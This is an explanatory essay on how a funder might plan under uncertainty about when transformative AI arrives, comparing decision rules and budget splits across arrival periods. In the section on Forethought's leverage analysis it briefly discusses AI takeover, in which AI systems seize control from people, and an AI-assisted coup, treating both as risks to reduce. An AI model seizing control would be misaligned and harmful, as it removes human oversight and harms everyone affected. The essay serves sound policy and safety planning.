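The researchers' ranking of capabilities depended on which ones they counted. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top in most versions. If that held up, governments could start on both before agreeing about which risks mattered most. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that could alter the course of a crisis without placing an unacceptable burden on others, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, and containing the deployment of an AI system in 32%.

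The researchers stress that these figures are only illustrative. They rated 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, each once or twice. They used their own judgement instead of a simulation, so the ratings reflect what a few people expect. They call the ratings "informed guesses" for things no government has ever tried.

Most other work on AI futures uses far fewer cases than Robust Decision Making would. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) offers five scenarios, developed partly by consulting experts. Girven describes 52 sessions at RAND in which policymakers, researchers and others played through one of nine crises involving artificial general intelligence. Such exercises can reveal things a modeller would forget, such as two officials who each think the other is in charge. But with so few scenarios, they can't show how far conditions have to change before a plan stops working.

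*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) works at a larger scale by using generative AI to rewrite and evaluate scenarios. Its researchers say this work would otherwise have cost too much. The method differs from running a model with explicit relations because the evaluations depend on a language model's predictions of what a policy would do, and nobody can vary the assumptions behind those predictions one at a time.

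No published study appears to have run Robust Decision Making on working models of when transformative AI will arrive or what it will do. Such a study could start from Tom Davidson's model, GATE and the AI Futures Project's model, which all produce different forecasts when someone changes their inputs. But these models were built for forecasting, and mostly lack a link between a planner's actions and the results the planner cares about. A model that forecasts when an automated coder will arrive cannot show whether a safety institute would have made any difference by then. Somebody would have to add those links with almost no data, and they might be the most uncertain part of the analysis.

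### What the search cannot find

The funder chose the ranges by judgement. If it had allowed for transformative AI arriving as late as 2086 instead of 2056, its plan would have failed in about 100 runs instead of 200, even though the plan and the world were the same. The rule's coverage and density would have stayed about the same, so they are safer to quote than the share of runs that fail.

The same problem affects collections of written scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards that threat. They also acknowledge that giving every scenario equal weight is not neutral, because whoever chooses the scenarios then decides how much weight each kind of future gets. Their own library of scenarios fits a world of fast AI progress better than one of slow progress.

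The ranges are partly implicit judgments about probability, as a critic could point out. But they distort the analysis less than probabilities would if the analyst uses the runs only to find the conditions under which the plan fails, and then asks openly how likely those conditions are.

Past data can also rule out some combinations. When David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared carbon taxes with technology subsidies in 2000, their model had 30 uncertain inputs. They kept only futures in which the model reproduced the growth and energy use of the previous fifty years, which left a varied set of 1,611. They based their conclusions on six of the inputs, so they had an algorithm search the others for a future that would overturn those conclusions. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. A modeller of transformative AI could require each run to reproduce the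 trends since 2019, but very different growth curves can fit those trends, as METR's data showed.

Like a sensitivity analysis, the search misses any error that every run shares. In all of the funder's runs, the institute opens on time and all researchers' work is equally useful. The funder never tested a future in which a government takes over AI research and shuts outsiders out, or one in which AI systems do the institute's work for almost nothing in 2033. To find such gaps, the funder could ask people who dislike the plan to describe how it would fail, then check whether the model can produce each of their stories. If it can't produce one, the funder has to add to the model or consider that story separately.

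Each run only works out what a set of assumptions implies, so going from 1,000 runs to 100,000 would estimate the rule's coverage more precisely but teach the funder nothing about AI. When there are many inputs and few failures, the algorithm can find a rule that fits by luck, so analysts should check it on new runs.

A board member who hears that a plan succeeded in 800 of 1,000 futures will probably take that as an 80% chance of success. The funder can prevent this by leaving the count out of its report and instead giving the board the two conditions for failure, the 22% threshold for early hiring, and a list of everything the model held fixed.

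## Choosing a decision rule when the models disagree

Hiring early for the institute was worth its cost to the funder under Models A and B but not under Model C. To decide, the funder needs a decision rule, a fixed way of choosing one plan based on each plan's results under the different models or in the different futures. Planners use several rules, which can lead to different choices from the same results.

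### Three plans and five rules

Suppose the funder has narrowed its options to three plans. Quick funds projects that finish within two or three years, Long funds projects that take about a decade, such as the institute, and Split funds the best projects of each kind. The funder scores each plan from 0 to 100 for how much good it would do if transformative AI arrived in each period, then uses each model's probabilities to calculate an expected score. Under Model A, for example, Long's expected score is 0.50 × 5 + 0.35 × 55 + 0.15 × 80, or 33.8.

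| Plan | 2027–2030 | 2031–2040 | After 2040 | Expected, Model A | Expected, Model B | Expected, Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 60 | 35 | 20 | 45.3 | 32.8 | 25.0 |
| Long | 5 | 55 | 80 | 33.8 | 57.5 | 71.3 |
| Split | 40 | 48 | 52 | 44.6 | 48.4 | 50.6 |

The funder can apply a rule to the scores for the three periods or to the expected scores under the three models.

| Rule | Winner across periods | Winner across models |
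|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | Long and Split tie | Long |
| Best worst case | Split | Split |
| At least 40 points in the most cases | Split | Split |
| Smallest maximum regret | Split | Long |
| Best plan in the most cases | Long | Long |

Quick never wins, so the choice is between Long and Split. Compared with Split, Long scores 35 points less if transformative AI arrives by 2030, 7 points more if it arrives in the 2030s, and 28 points more if it arrives later.

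### Averages

Averaging the expected scores with equal weights gives 54.2 for Long, 47.9 for Split and 34.3 for Quick. This is the same as calculating expected value from the plain average of the models. Including the 20% catch-all changes each figure by at most 0.2.

Long stays ahead even if the weights change a good deal. Doubling Model A's weight relative to the others still leaves Long two points ahead. If Models B and C share the remaining weight equally, Split overtakes Long only when Model A gets more than about 58%, and Quick comes first only when Model A gets about 97%. The ranking is more sensitive to the scores. If Long scored 65 instead of 80 for arrival after 2040, Split would be slightly ahead. The funder chose the scores by judgement, so Long's six-point lead is not decisive.

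Averaging across the periods follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. Long and Split then tie at 46.7, but the tie depends on how the funder divided the future into periods. If the funder split the years after 2040 into two periods with the same scores, Long would win by 55 to 48. Averaging across models has a similar weakness when two of them are versions of the same model.

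### Worst cases and minimum standards

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1945 that people who don't know the probabilities should choose the plan with the best worst case. Split's lowest score in any period is 40, compared with 20 for Quick and 5 for Long.

Wald's rule suits a funder that could not recover from a very bad result, but it ignores how likely that result is. If early arrival had only a 1% chance, Long's expected score would be about 68 and Split's about 50, but Split would still win under Wald's rule.

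Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, calls Wald's rule extremely conservative. In his example, you may open one of several envelopes. One holds either $201 or $202, and another might hold only $2 or might hold millions. Under Wald's rule, you open the first because its worst outcome is $199 better, even though you give up a chance of millions. If you treat the listed amounts as equally likely, you open the other.

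A less extreme approach is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting a result that is good enough. *What Makes A Good Decision?* proposes "robust satisficing", choosing the option that gives a good enough outcome in the widest set of circumstances. If good enough means at least 40 points, Split passes in all three periods, Long in two and Quick in one.

### Regret over periods and regret over models

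A plan's regret is the gap between its score and the best score that any available plan achieves in the same case. The rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

| Plan | 2027–2030 | 2031–2040 | After 2040 | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 24.8 | 46.3 |
| Long | 55 | 0 | 0 | 11.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Split | 20 | 7 | 28 | 0.7 | 9.1 | 20.7 |

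Across the periods, the largest regrets are 60 for Quick, 55 for Long and 28 for Split, so Split wins. Across the models, they are 46.3 for Quick, 11.5 for Long and 20.7 for Split, so Long wins. Measuring regret as a percentage of the best score gives the same winners.

The results differ because Long's regret of 55 is for a future in which transformative AI has arrived by 2030. Even under Model A, this has only a 50% chance of happening, and Long does better than Quick if it doesn't. The funder should therefore compare periods if it is more worried about being unprepared for early arrival, and models if it is more worried about backing the wrong one.

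Both versions lose information. Comparing periods ignores the models' probabilities, so a period counts the same whether its probability is 5% or 75%. Comparing models averages Long's score of 5 with other scores, so the 5 no longer appears.

Real plans can also rank differently under different measures. In 2015, Jonathan Herman and colleagues applied several definitions of robustness to water supply planning in North Carolina. They found that the choice of definition, along with other choices of method, led to substantially different plans.

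### Whether a rational planner always has probabilities

Some philosophers and economists think that expected value is the only rule the funder needs. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in the 1950s that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected value with a single set of probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, quote the philosopher John Broome, who grants that the evidence on climate change does not settle all the probabilities but advises making a best guess anyway: "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded". On this view, the funder handles model uncertainty by weighting each model, and then chooses Long.

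Supporters of expected value can also argue that if a funder considers the three models equally good but chooses Split, it is acting as if it trusted Model A more than it does.

The opposing view is that the evidence sometimes does not justify any single set of probabilities. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) begins with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. You win $100 if you correctly name the colour of a ball drawn at random. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the urn with known proportions.

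No set of probabilities fits those preferences. Preferring the known urn when betting on red implies that red has less than a 50% chance in the other urn, and preferring it when betting on black implies the same about black. But the two chances must add up to 100%.

Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people have too little information about the unknown urn to settle on one probability, so they consider a whole set and judge each bet by the lowest expected value in the set:

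value of a plan = min over P in C of E_P(score)

where C is the set of probability distributions that the person considers possible and E_P is the expected score under distribution P. If someone thinks the unknown urn might contain anywhere from 40 to 60 red balls, a bet on either colour is worth $40, compared with $50 for the known urn.

In 1989 they published a proof that a person whose preferences satisfy their axioms acts as if following this rule. The axioms weaken one of the usual conditions for expected value to make room for hedging. For example, if you toss a fair coin to choose which colour to bet on in the unknown urn, you have exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. The new axioms, unlike those for ordinary expected value, allow you to prefer the coin toss to either bet on its own even if you consider the two bets equally good.

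For the funder, C contains the three models and every weighted average of them. An average can never give a plan a lower expected score than the least favourable model does, so the funder only has to check the three models. The lowest expected scores are 44.6 for Split, 33.8 for Long and 25 for Quick, so the rule selects Split. If C contained every possible distribution, including certainty of early arrival, the rule would be the same as Wald's worst case across periods.

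The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a related approach called robust control. A planner starts from one model and looks for a policy that holds up under the most damaging alternative models, giving less weight to alternatives that differ more from the starting model.

A cautious planner could refuse to rank two plans unless all the models agree on which is better. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls choosing one plan over another "objectively rational" if its expected value is at least as high under every distribution in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected value is at least as high. The funder can't rank any two of its plans by the objective standard, because in each pair one plan is better under Model A and the other under Models B and C. The subjective standard is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, so it favours Split.

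Ellsberg's experiment shows what people prefer but does not prove that they are right to prefer it. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem shows that their rule is coherent, but a supporter of expected value can still reject the axiom about hedging. The rule also has a practical problem, because including Model A can decide the result, however little the funder trusts it. If the funder removed Model A from its list, Long's lowest expected score would rise to 57.5 and Split's only to 48.4.

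### Mogensen and Thorstad on robust satisficing

RAND's Robust Decision Making is usually associated with robust satisficing. Some of its practitioners avoid recommending any decision rule, and *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* says the method aims to support discussion rather than dictate a single solution. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that preferring robustness is still a claim about how people should decide, and that it needs justification.

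They compare several versions of the rule. A planner can ask whether a plan does acceptably across futures, or whether its expected value is acceptable across probability distributions. "Acceptable" can mean having low regret, as it usually does in RAND's work, or passing a fixed threshold. They also compare these rules with the domain criterion, which Martin Starr proposed in 1966. This criterion favours the plan that is best, not merely acceptable, under the largest share of probability distributions.

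RAND argues for robustness mainly because relying on a single best guess is dangerous. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that planners who follow Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule also judge each plan by a single distribution, the least favourable one. Suppose two tax policies do about equally well when markets work perfectly and about equally badly when markets fail severely, but one does much better in between. Someone who compared only the lowest expected values would miss that advantage and might choose the other policy because it was very slightly better in the worst case.

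One argument for accepting a good enough option instead of looking for the best comes from voting theory. In this argument, each probability distribution is a voter. The domain criterion is like an ordinary election, in which each voter names one favourite. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which voters support every candidate they find acceptable. Among the funder's models, Long wins the ordinary election with two votes to Quick's one. If the standard for an acceptable option is 40 points, Split wins the approval vote with three votes, ahead of Long with two and Quick with one.

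Approval voting avoids the vote splitting that can occur in ordinary elections when similar options compete. Suppose 60% of voters want a climate policy that combines a tax with subsidies, and 40% want a tax alone. If the ballot lists two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split evenly between them, and the tax wins with 40%. Under approval voting, most of those supporters would vote for both versions, so one of them would probably win. Vote splitting matters for planning because a planner can divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

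This is a good argument against the domain criterion but not against expected value, because a plan's expected value doesn't depend on how many other plans are on the list. Adding up each plan's expected scores under all the models and choosing the plan with the highest total is a voting method without a threshold, and it gives the same result as expected value with equal weights. Mogensen and Thorstad say that the strongest obstacle to justifying the rule is that some other voting method without a threshold might be better than approval voting.

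They also worry that robust satisficing relies on the probabilities it is supposed to avoid. To say that one plan does acceptably under "more" distributions than another, a planner has to measure how large each group of distributions is. If that measure is a probability, the planner can use it to average the distributions into one, as the funder did with its models, and then calculate expected value.

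One possible reply is that the measure isn't a probability, because no single distribution in the set has to be correct. If the evidence is vague, the right state of mind may be the whole set. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade, partly because planners often speak of probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct set exists. The reply is weaker still when a planner counts futures, since exactly one will happen.

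Experience cannot settle the matter yet either, because planners have used these methods for only a few decades and the policies in question may take much longer to play out. Mogensen and Thorstad draw no firm conclusion and say the rule deserves further study.

### Adding a plan that nobody wants

Regret has a fault similar to vote-splitting. Suppose someone offers the funder a crash programme that scores 95 for early arrival, 25 for the 2030s and 0 for later arrival. Its average expected score is 30.5, the lowest of the four plans, and its regret under Model C is 61.5. The funder would not choose it under any of the five rules.

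But the crash programme's expected score of 56.3 under Model A is now the best available, which raises Long's regret under that model from 11.5 to 22.5. Split's largest regret is still 20.7, so Split now has the smallest maximum regret across the models, although neither Long nor Split has changed.

The usual defence of regret is that people judge decision-makers against the options they turned down, and decision-makers want to avoid looking foolish later. That is a real concern for a public official, but the defence is less convincing here because nobody would criticise the funder for failing to match a programme it had good reasons to reject.

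Mogensen and Thorstad think avoiding such reversals matters more, so they prefer a fixed threshold. They also argue that a fixed threshold suits catastrophes better. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret, but the result would still be a catastrophe.

### Whether thresholds are arbitrary

A funder that uses a fixed threshold could choose the plan it prefers first and then set the threshold to favour that plan. In the approval vote among the funder's models, Split wins outright at any threshold from 34 to 44 points and ties with Long from 45 to 48. Long wins from 49 upwards.

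Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, argues that the threshold should come from what the decision-maker needs. A regulator, for example, might require the chance of an accident to be below one in a million per year. Even people who talk about maximising often need less than the maximum. A stockbroker may promise to maximise clients' wealth but mainly needs to do better than other brokers. Ben-Haim considers it reasonable for the choice to change with the threshold, because people with different needs should choose differently.

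This answers the objection when the standard reflects a real need. No regulator requires the funder to score 40 points, and 40 is exactly Split's lowest score, so a critic would have reason to be suspicious. With a standard of 41, no plan would pass in every period. The funder can address this by deciding, before it scores the plans, what result it could not accept, and then checking whether nearby standards lead to the same choice.

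### Searching outward from a best guess

Ben-Haim also developed info-gap decision theory, which measures how wrong a best guess can be before a plan stops meeting its requirement. The planner starts from the best guess and considers wider and wider regions around it. As Sniedovich sets it out, the robustness of plan q is

robustness(q) = the largest α for which R(q, u) ≥ r for every u in U(α)

Here u is the unknown quantity, U(α) is the region of size α around the best guess, R is the plan's result, and r is the result the planner requires. The planner chooses the plan with the largest robustness.

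Suppose the funder takes the average of its models as its best guess and requires an expected score of 45. The expected scores of Long and Split would fall most if the best guess put too much probability on arrival after 2040 and too little on arrival by 2030. Long can tolerate an error of 12 percentage points before its expected score falls below 45, and Split can tolerate 24. Quick misses the requirement even if the best guess is correct. Split is therefore the most robust plan. If the funder required 47 instead, Long could tolerate nearly 10 points and Split only 7, so Long would be the most robust.

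Sniedovich's first criticism is that info-gap is a special case of Wald's rule, not the radically new theory that Ben-Haim claimed. His proof treats the method as a game. The planner chooses a plan and a region, and nature then chooses the worst point in that region. The planner receives α if the plan still meets the requirement and nothing if it fails. Choosing the plan and region with the best worst case gives exactly the info-gap answer. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* adds that the method is equivalent to an established measure called the radius of stability.

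Sniedovich's other, more serious criticism is that the search begins at one estimate, which could be badly wrong under severe uncertainty. A plan can do well throughout the region around a poor estimate and still fail in the region that contains the truth. He concludes that the method "simply takes no notice of" severe uncertainty.

The funder's numbers support him, because they show that the choice of starting point could decide the result before the search began. If the funder started from Model A instead of the average and still required 45 points, Quick would be the only plan to meet the requirement, with 45.3. Split would miss it by less than half a point.

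Ben-Haim accepts that models can be badly wrong, but argues that people still have to use them because refusing to act without certainty would be worse. He adds that robust choices are often likely to succeed, and points to evidence that foraging animals and financial investors make them. Both face similar choices repeatedly, so bad strategies die out or lose money. The funder will see transformative AI arrive at most once, so this evidence is a weak guide to its choice. Info-gap is still useful for checking how much error a plan can tolerate when the planner has a good estimate, but under deep uncertainty the planner should repeat the search from several starting points.

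The funder decides that it must have done some useful work whenever transformative AI arrives. Long's score of 5 for early arrival fails this test, and the funder also considers Quick's score of 20 for late arrival too low. Split is the only option that meets a minimum of anywhere from 21 to 40 points in every period, so the exact number matters little. The funder provisionally chooses Split, even though its expected score is about six points lower than Long's.

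## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

The funder has provisionally chosen Split, but it still has to decide how much money to aim at each period. It forecasts only a 24% chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2030, so it needs a reason to aim much more than a quarter of its budget at that period.

### Hedging and leverage

One possible reason to prepare for an unlikely future is to hedge, which limits the loss if that future comes. Homeowners insure against fire even though they expect to pay the insurer more than they get back, because an uninsured fire could ruin them. Another possible reason is leverage, which means that the same work does more good in one future than in another. Training officials to handle an AI emergency is a hedge if a funder's other grants would be useless in that emergency. It also has leverage if hardly anyone else pays for such training, because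 each dollar then achieves more than it would after governments begin spending heavily.

A hedge can be worthwhile even if it lowers the average result, but once someone has hedged against a loss, a second hedge against it adds little. Spending money where it has more leverage raises the average result, and if the leverage is high enough, it could make sense to spend most of the money preparing for an unlikely future.

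### A rule for dividing the money

Suppose that each doubling of the effort aimed at a period adds the same amount of good if transformative AI arrives then. Returns then diminish logarithmically, and the expected good is

V = p₁L₁ log x₁ + p₂L₂ log x₂ + p₃L₃ log x₃

where p is the probability of arrival in a period, L is the leverage of work aimed at it, and x is its share of the effort. A little more effort on period i adds good at the rate pᵢLᵢ/xᵢ. If that rate were higher for one period than for another, the funder could do better by moving money towards it, so under the best division the rates are equal. This gives

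xᵢ = pᵢLᵢ / (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃)

Effort should therefore be proportional to probability times leverage. The table uses the plain average of the funder's three models, 23%, 33% and 43%, with invented leverages. (Using the forecast with the catch-all changes the first row by less than two percentage points.)

| Assumption | 2027–2030 | 2031–2040 | After 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverages of 3, 1.5 and 1 | 43% | 31% | 27% |
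| Leverages of 1, 1.5 and 1 | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| Equal leverages | 23% | 33% | 43% |
| Leverages of 3, 1.5 and 1, faster diminishing returns | 38% | 32% | 30% |

(Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

Cutting the early leverage from 3 to 1 more than halves the early share. How returns diminish matters less. In the last row, doubling the effort on a period halves the harm that remains, so the best shares are proportional to the square root of the product of probability and leverage. But if returns did not diminish at all, the funder should spend everything on the period with the highest product, which is 2027–2030 if the early leverage is 3 and 2031–2040 if it is 1.

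The rule applies to everyone's combined effort. Suppose other organisations spend $90 million, including $54 million aimed at arrival by 2030, and the funder has $10 million. Under the rule, $43 million of the combined $100 million should go towards early arrival. The others already exceed that, so the funder should aim all its money at later periods. If the others aimed only $27 million at early arrival and divided the rest according to the rule, the funder should aim all its money at early arrival. A small funder therefore needs to know what others are doing at least as much as it needs a better forecast.

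### Ord's case for a broad forecast

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should stop debating whether transformative AI will come early or late and should plan for both. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median date for its arrival is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years after he wrote the essay.

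Ord's main argument against narrow forecasts is that well-informed people disagree. Someone with a narrow forecast has to think it very unlikely that any of the equally capable people who disagree see things more clearly. Many of those people also have wide forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting early arrival, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord divides that forecast by American presidential terms and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for all later ones. Someone who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

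Disagreement is a good reason for a wide forecast, though some of it comes from people defining the event differently. But a wide forecast isn't enough to decide how to divide the money. Ord's median and interval are consistent with any chance from 10% to 50% of arrival within five years. He puts it at about 20%, close to the funder's 24% for the period to the end of 2030.

Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little to hedge against early arrival. But he suspects people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival, which leaves them poorly prepared for late arrival. He isn't sure, because it is hard to find out what everyone is working on.

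In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord compares the problem to living near a volcano. Some experts say it could erupt within a year, and others say it will take ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the first group is right. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, because they could save the town if the eruption is ten years away, even though they would be useless if it came within a year. The experts' disagreement doesn't entitle the mayor to pick whichever date is more convenient.

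### What late arrival changes

Plans for late arrival also have to work in a different world. Ord points out that if transformative AI comes in 2035, today's leading AI companies may have lost their lead, perhaps after a stock market crash. American limits on chip exports may have pushed China into building a chip industry that overtakes the West's. Unemployment may have made voters willing to support rules that no politician would propose now. Ord therefore recommends relying less on the people currently in charge and avoiding claims that would discredit the people making them if nothing dramatic happens by 2035.

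Late arrival leaves time for work that pays off slowly, such as founding an organisation, training students or starting a research field. Ord's example is a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real impact, from planning it to readers acting on it. Since he gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have.

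The 80% figure applies if the book does all its good as soon as the five years are up. Suppose its influence instead builds evenly from 2032 to 2040 and stops if transformative AI arrives. Under the funder's forecast, with the probability for 2031–2040 spread evenly, the book would keep slightly less than 60% of its value. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord similarly says that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value.

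Even so, losses of this size rule out fewer projects than people might expect. A project that keeps 80% of its value beats a quick alternative if it would otherwise have been more than 1.25 times as good, and one that keeps 60% has to have been about 1.7 times as good. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it stays their best option about half the time after they allow for the chance that AI arrives first. His example is Giving What We Can, an organisation he helped to launch in 2009 to encourage giving to effective charities, which now has more than 10,000 members. He chose it knowing that it had succeeded, whereas someone deciding today also has to consider the organisations that never attracted many members.

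Long projects also need stable support, and forecasts change quickly. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls making a video about why many experts had moved their dates later. By the time he published it, opinion was already moving back toward earlier dates. If such a change moved ten percentage points of the funder's forecast from the years after 2040 to the years before 2031, the rule would raise the early share from 43% to 55%. A funder that followed every change like this would abandon many five-year projects before they finished.

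### Whether early arrival offers more leverage

In the discussion of Ord's essay, some readers accepted the broad forecast but thought most people should still work on early arrival. They argued that few people work on these problems now, that planning is easier for a world much like today's, and that early arrival is more dangerous, so there is more harm to prevent. Ord agrees that the shortage of people gives current work an advantage, which can matter more than the chance of finishing too late.

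Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines the argument in more detail. It compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. That automation would probably come before transformative AI as the funder defines it. The note separates two ways of doing good. The first is to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. The value of this work is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future that people would lose in a takeover. The second is to improve the future if there is no takeover. The value of that work is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

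Preventing a takeover achieves less if the world then falls under a dictatorship. Two researchers estimated the value of a future without a takeover by multiplying four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes nearly all power, that no other catastrophe happens, that enough of the people in charge have good values, and that they don't go wrong in acting on those values. The result was 30% to 50% higher for arrival in 2035 than in 2027. An AI-assisted coup seemed more likely if progress was sudden, as it might be in 2027. The result was lower for 2045 than for 2035, mainly because the researchers expected authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence by then.

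These figures are fragile. Each researcher made up the inputs, and one set of probabilities for 2045 multiplies to about 0.16, not the 0.14 reported. Correcting this would reduce the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75% in that researcher's estimates. Forethought says that making the estimates on another day could have changed which date came out ahead. The comparison is more useful for showing which quantities an argument about leverage has to include than for the figures themselves.

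One of those quantities is growth in resources. The note puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, at 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, each dollar available now would become $2.40 to $7.50 after nine years. Early spending therefore needs enough leverage to make up for that lost growth. But there may be fewer good uses for late money if governments have started to spend heavily on the same problems.

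The best division also depends on who is making it. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably have most leverage if automation comes early, because there would be no time to train anyone else. Funders probably have more if it comes nearer to 2035, since large sums take time to spend well. People trying to improve the future beyond avoiding a takeover may have most if it comes more than ten years from now. The funder's invented early leverage of 3 may therefore be too high, since the funder has money but no staff who could start work immediately.

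### Whether early work transfers better

Another reply to Ord was that work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is often useless if AI comes early. A method for detecting dangerous behaviour in today's systems might still help in 2040, but a student who starts a long degree now may not have finished if AI arrives by 2030.

Transfer between periods could affect the rule more than leverage does. Suppose each dollar aimed at arrival by 2030 also does as much good in each later period as 25 cents aimed at that period, while money aimed at a later period helps only in that period. With leverages of 3, 1.5 and 1, the best early share doubles from 43% to 86%. If the early leverage is 1, it doubles from 20% to 40%. But if each dollar aimed at any period were worth 25 cents in both of the others, the early share would be only 52% with an early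 leverage of 3. Most of the increase therefore comes from assuming that transfer works only from the early period to later ones.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the work done for early arrival stays useful if AI comes late. Forethought agrees that early work builds a research community that could move on to other problems, but says that some work for late arrival has to start now. An institute that needs ten years to become useful would have to start by 2026 to help in 2036. Early work can also do harm if AI comes late. Critics accuse AI companies of using the prospect of early arrival to justify racing ahead, by arguing that careful developers should get there first. Funders could collect better evidence by checking how much of the work funded several years ago in expectation of early arrival is still used.

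Other readers disputed Ord's claim that people working on AI risk already hedge strongly against early arrival. They thought these people had put a great deal of effort into technical research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, but too little into slowing AI down so that this research has time to succeed. They added that researchers working on many other problems hadn't explained how anyone would solve them if AI came early. If so, the total spent on early arrival is a poor measure of how well people are protected, because most of it may support the same few hedges. The funder must also divide its early share among different kinds of work, and its three-period rule can't help with that.

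### Policies that depend on the date

The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, which language models drafted under human review, gives the arguments for and against putting extra weight on early arrival. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards while governments improvise the rules. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, the apparent downside of preparing in the 2020s is that governments trained experts and built ways of testing AI systems earlier than necessary, though both would be useful anyway.

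However, money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones. Hasty regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hinder open-source developers, and discourage research whose lost benefits can't be measured. The report also warns that a large enough catastrophe, however unlikely, can seem to justify almost any precaution.

The two arguments mostly concern different policies. The first applies to testing laboratories, for example, and the second to a strict licensing law. Someone could accept both arguments, supporting the laboratories and opposing the law, without changing their forecast. Sarma and colleagues similarly divide policies into those worth having whenever the technology arrives and those that make sense only for some arrival dates.

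For governments, the first group includes technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and track their progress, and forums for coordinating with other countries. For AI companies it includes safety research, and for research funders it includes better forecasting and measurement. These would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030, in 2050 or through an entirely different technology. The second group includes strict near-term safety requirements, which assume early arrival, and waiting to see what happens to jobs before helping workers adjust, which assumes late arrival. The report recommends that decision-makers state such assumptions openly and reconsider them as evidence comes in.

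The division is useful, but "any date" is too strong. By the report's own account, many of the preparations it describes would not be ready in time on the earliest dates it considers credible. Even a policy that would help on every date can be a poor use of money if the same money would do more good elsewhere.

The funder can divide its own budget in a similar way. Whether early leverage is 1 or 3, the rule assigns at least 20% to arrival by 2030, 31% to the 2030s and 27% to later years. Those minimums add up to about 77% of the budget, allowing for rounding, so only the remaining 23% depends on which leverage is right. The funder provisionally assigns that 23% to early arrival too, which raises the early share to 43%, but spends it on work that should stay useful later, such as methods for testing AI systems. That way, the part of the budget that rests on the most doubtful assumption would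 lose the least if that assumption were wrong.

### Acting on flawed models

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) criticises the model behind *AI 2027* and objects to people basing life decisions on it. It advises looking for plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" and avoiding actions that would badly backfire if the forecast was wrong.

Critics replied that people can use "robust" to justify doing nothing. Most people have not changed their plans because of AI, so urging caution on the few who have done so addresses the smaller problem. Staying in the same job also relies on a model, usually an unstated one in which the next ten years resemble the last ten. People who act on forecasts of early arrival tend to make changes like moving into AI safety work, saving more or putting off buying a house. These changes have drawbacks, but most people could recover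 from them if AI came late.

Some critics also asked which model titotal would use instead, but a flawed model isn't always better than none. In the 2010s, European politicians defended spending cuts with an economics paper on government debt, and its case looked much weaker after other researchers corrected a spreadsheet error. People who had never seen the paper might have made better decisions. Titotal's defenders suggested using a wide range of models and giving little weight to any one of them, which is roughly what the funder has done.

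Defenders of the forecast largely accepted the advice against actions that would backfire if AI came late. They still objected that nobody can weigh such actions without some idea of how likely early arrival is, and that titotal gave no figure. A planner can put off choosing a probability, as the funder did when it worked out that early hiring was worth paying for if the chance of early arrival was above 22%. But the planner eventually has to judge whether the chance is more plausibly above or below that figure.

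The harder question is whether good robust plans exist. A person who expects transformative AI within five years might take a junior job in government immediately, while someone who expects it in thirty might spend a decade becoming an expert first. Someone who tried to do both might do both badly. The funder is in a better position because it can pay for the best projects of each kind, before returns diminish. Split therefore scores 40, 48 and 52 in the three periods, whereas putting half the money into Quick and half into Long would score 32.5, 45 and 50 if half the money brought half the results.

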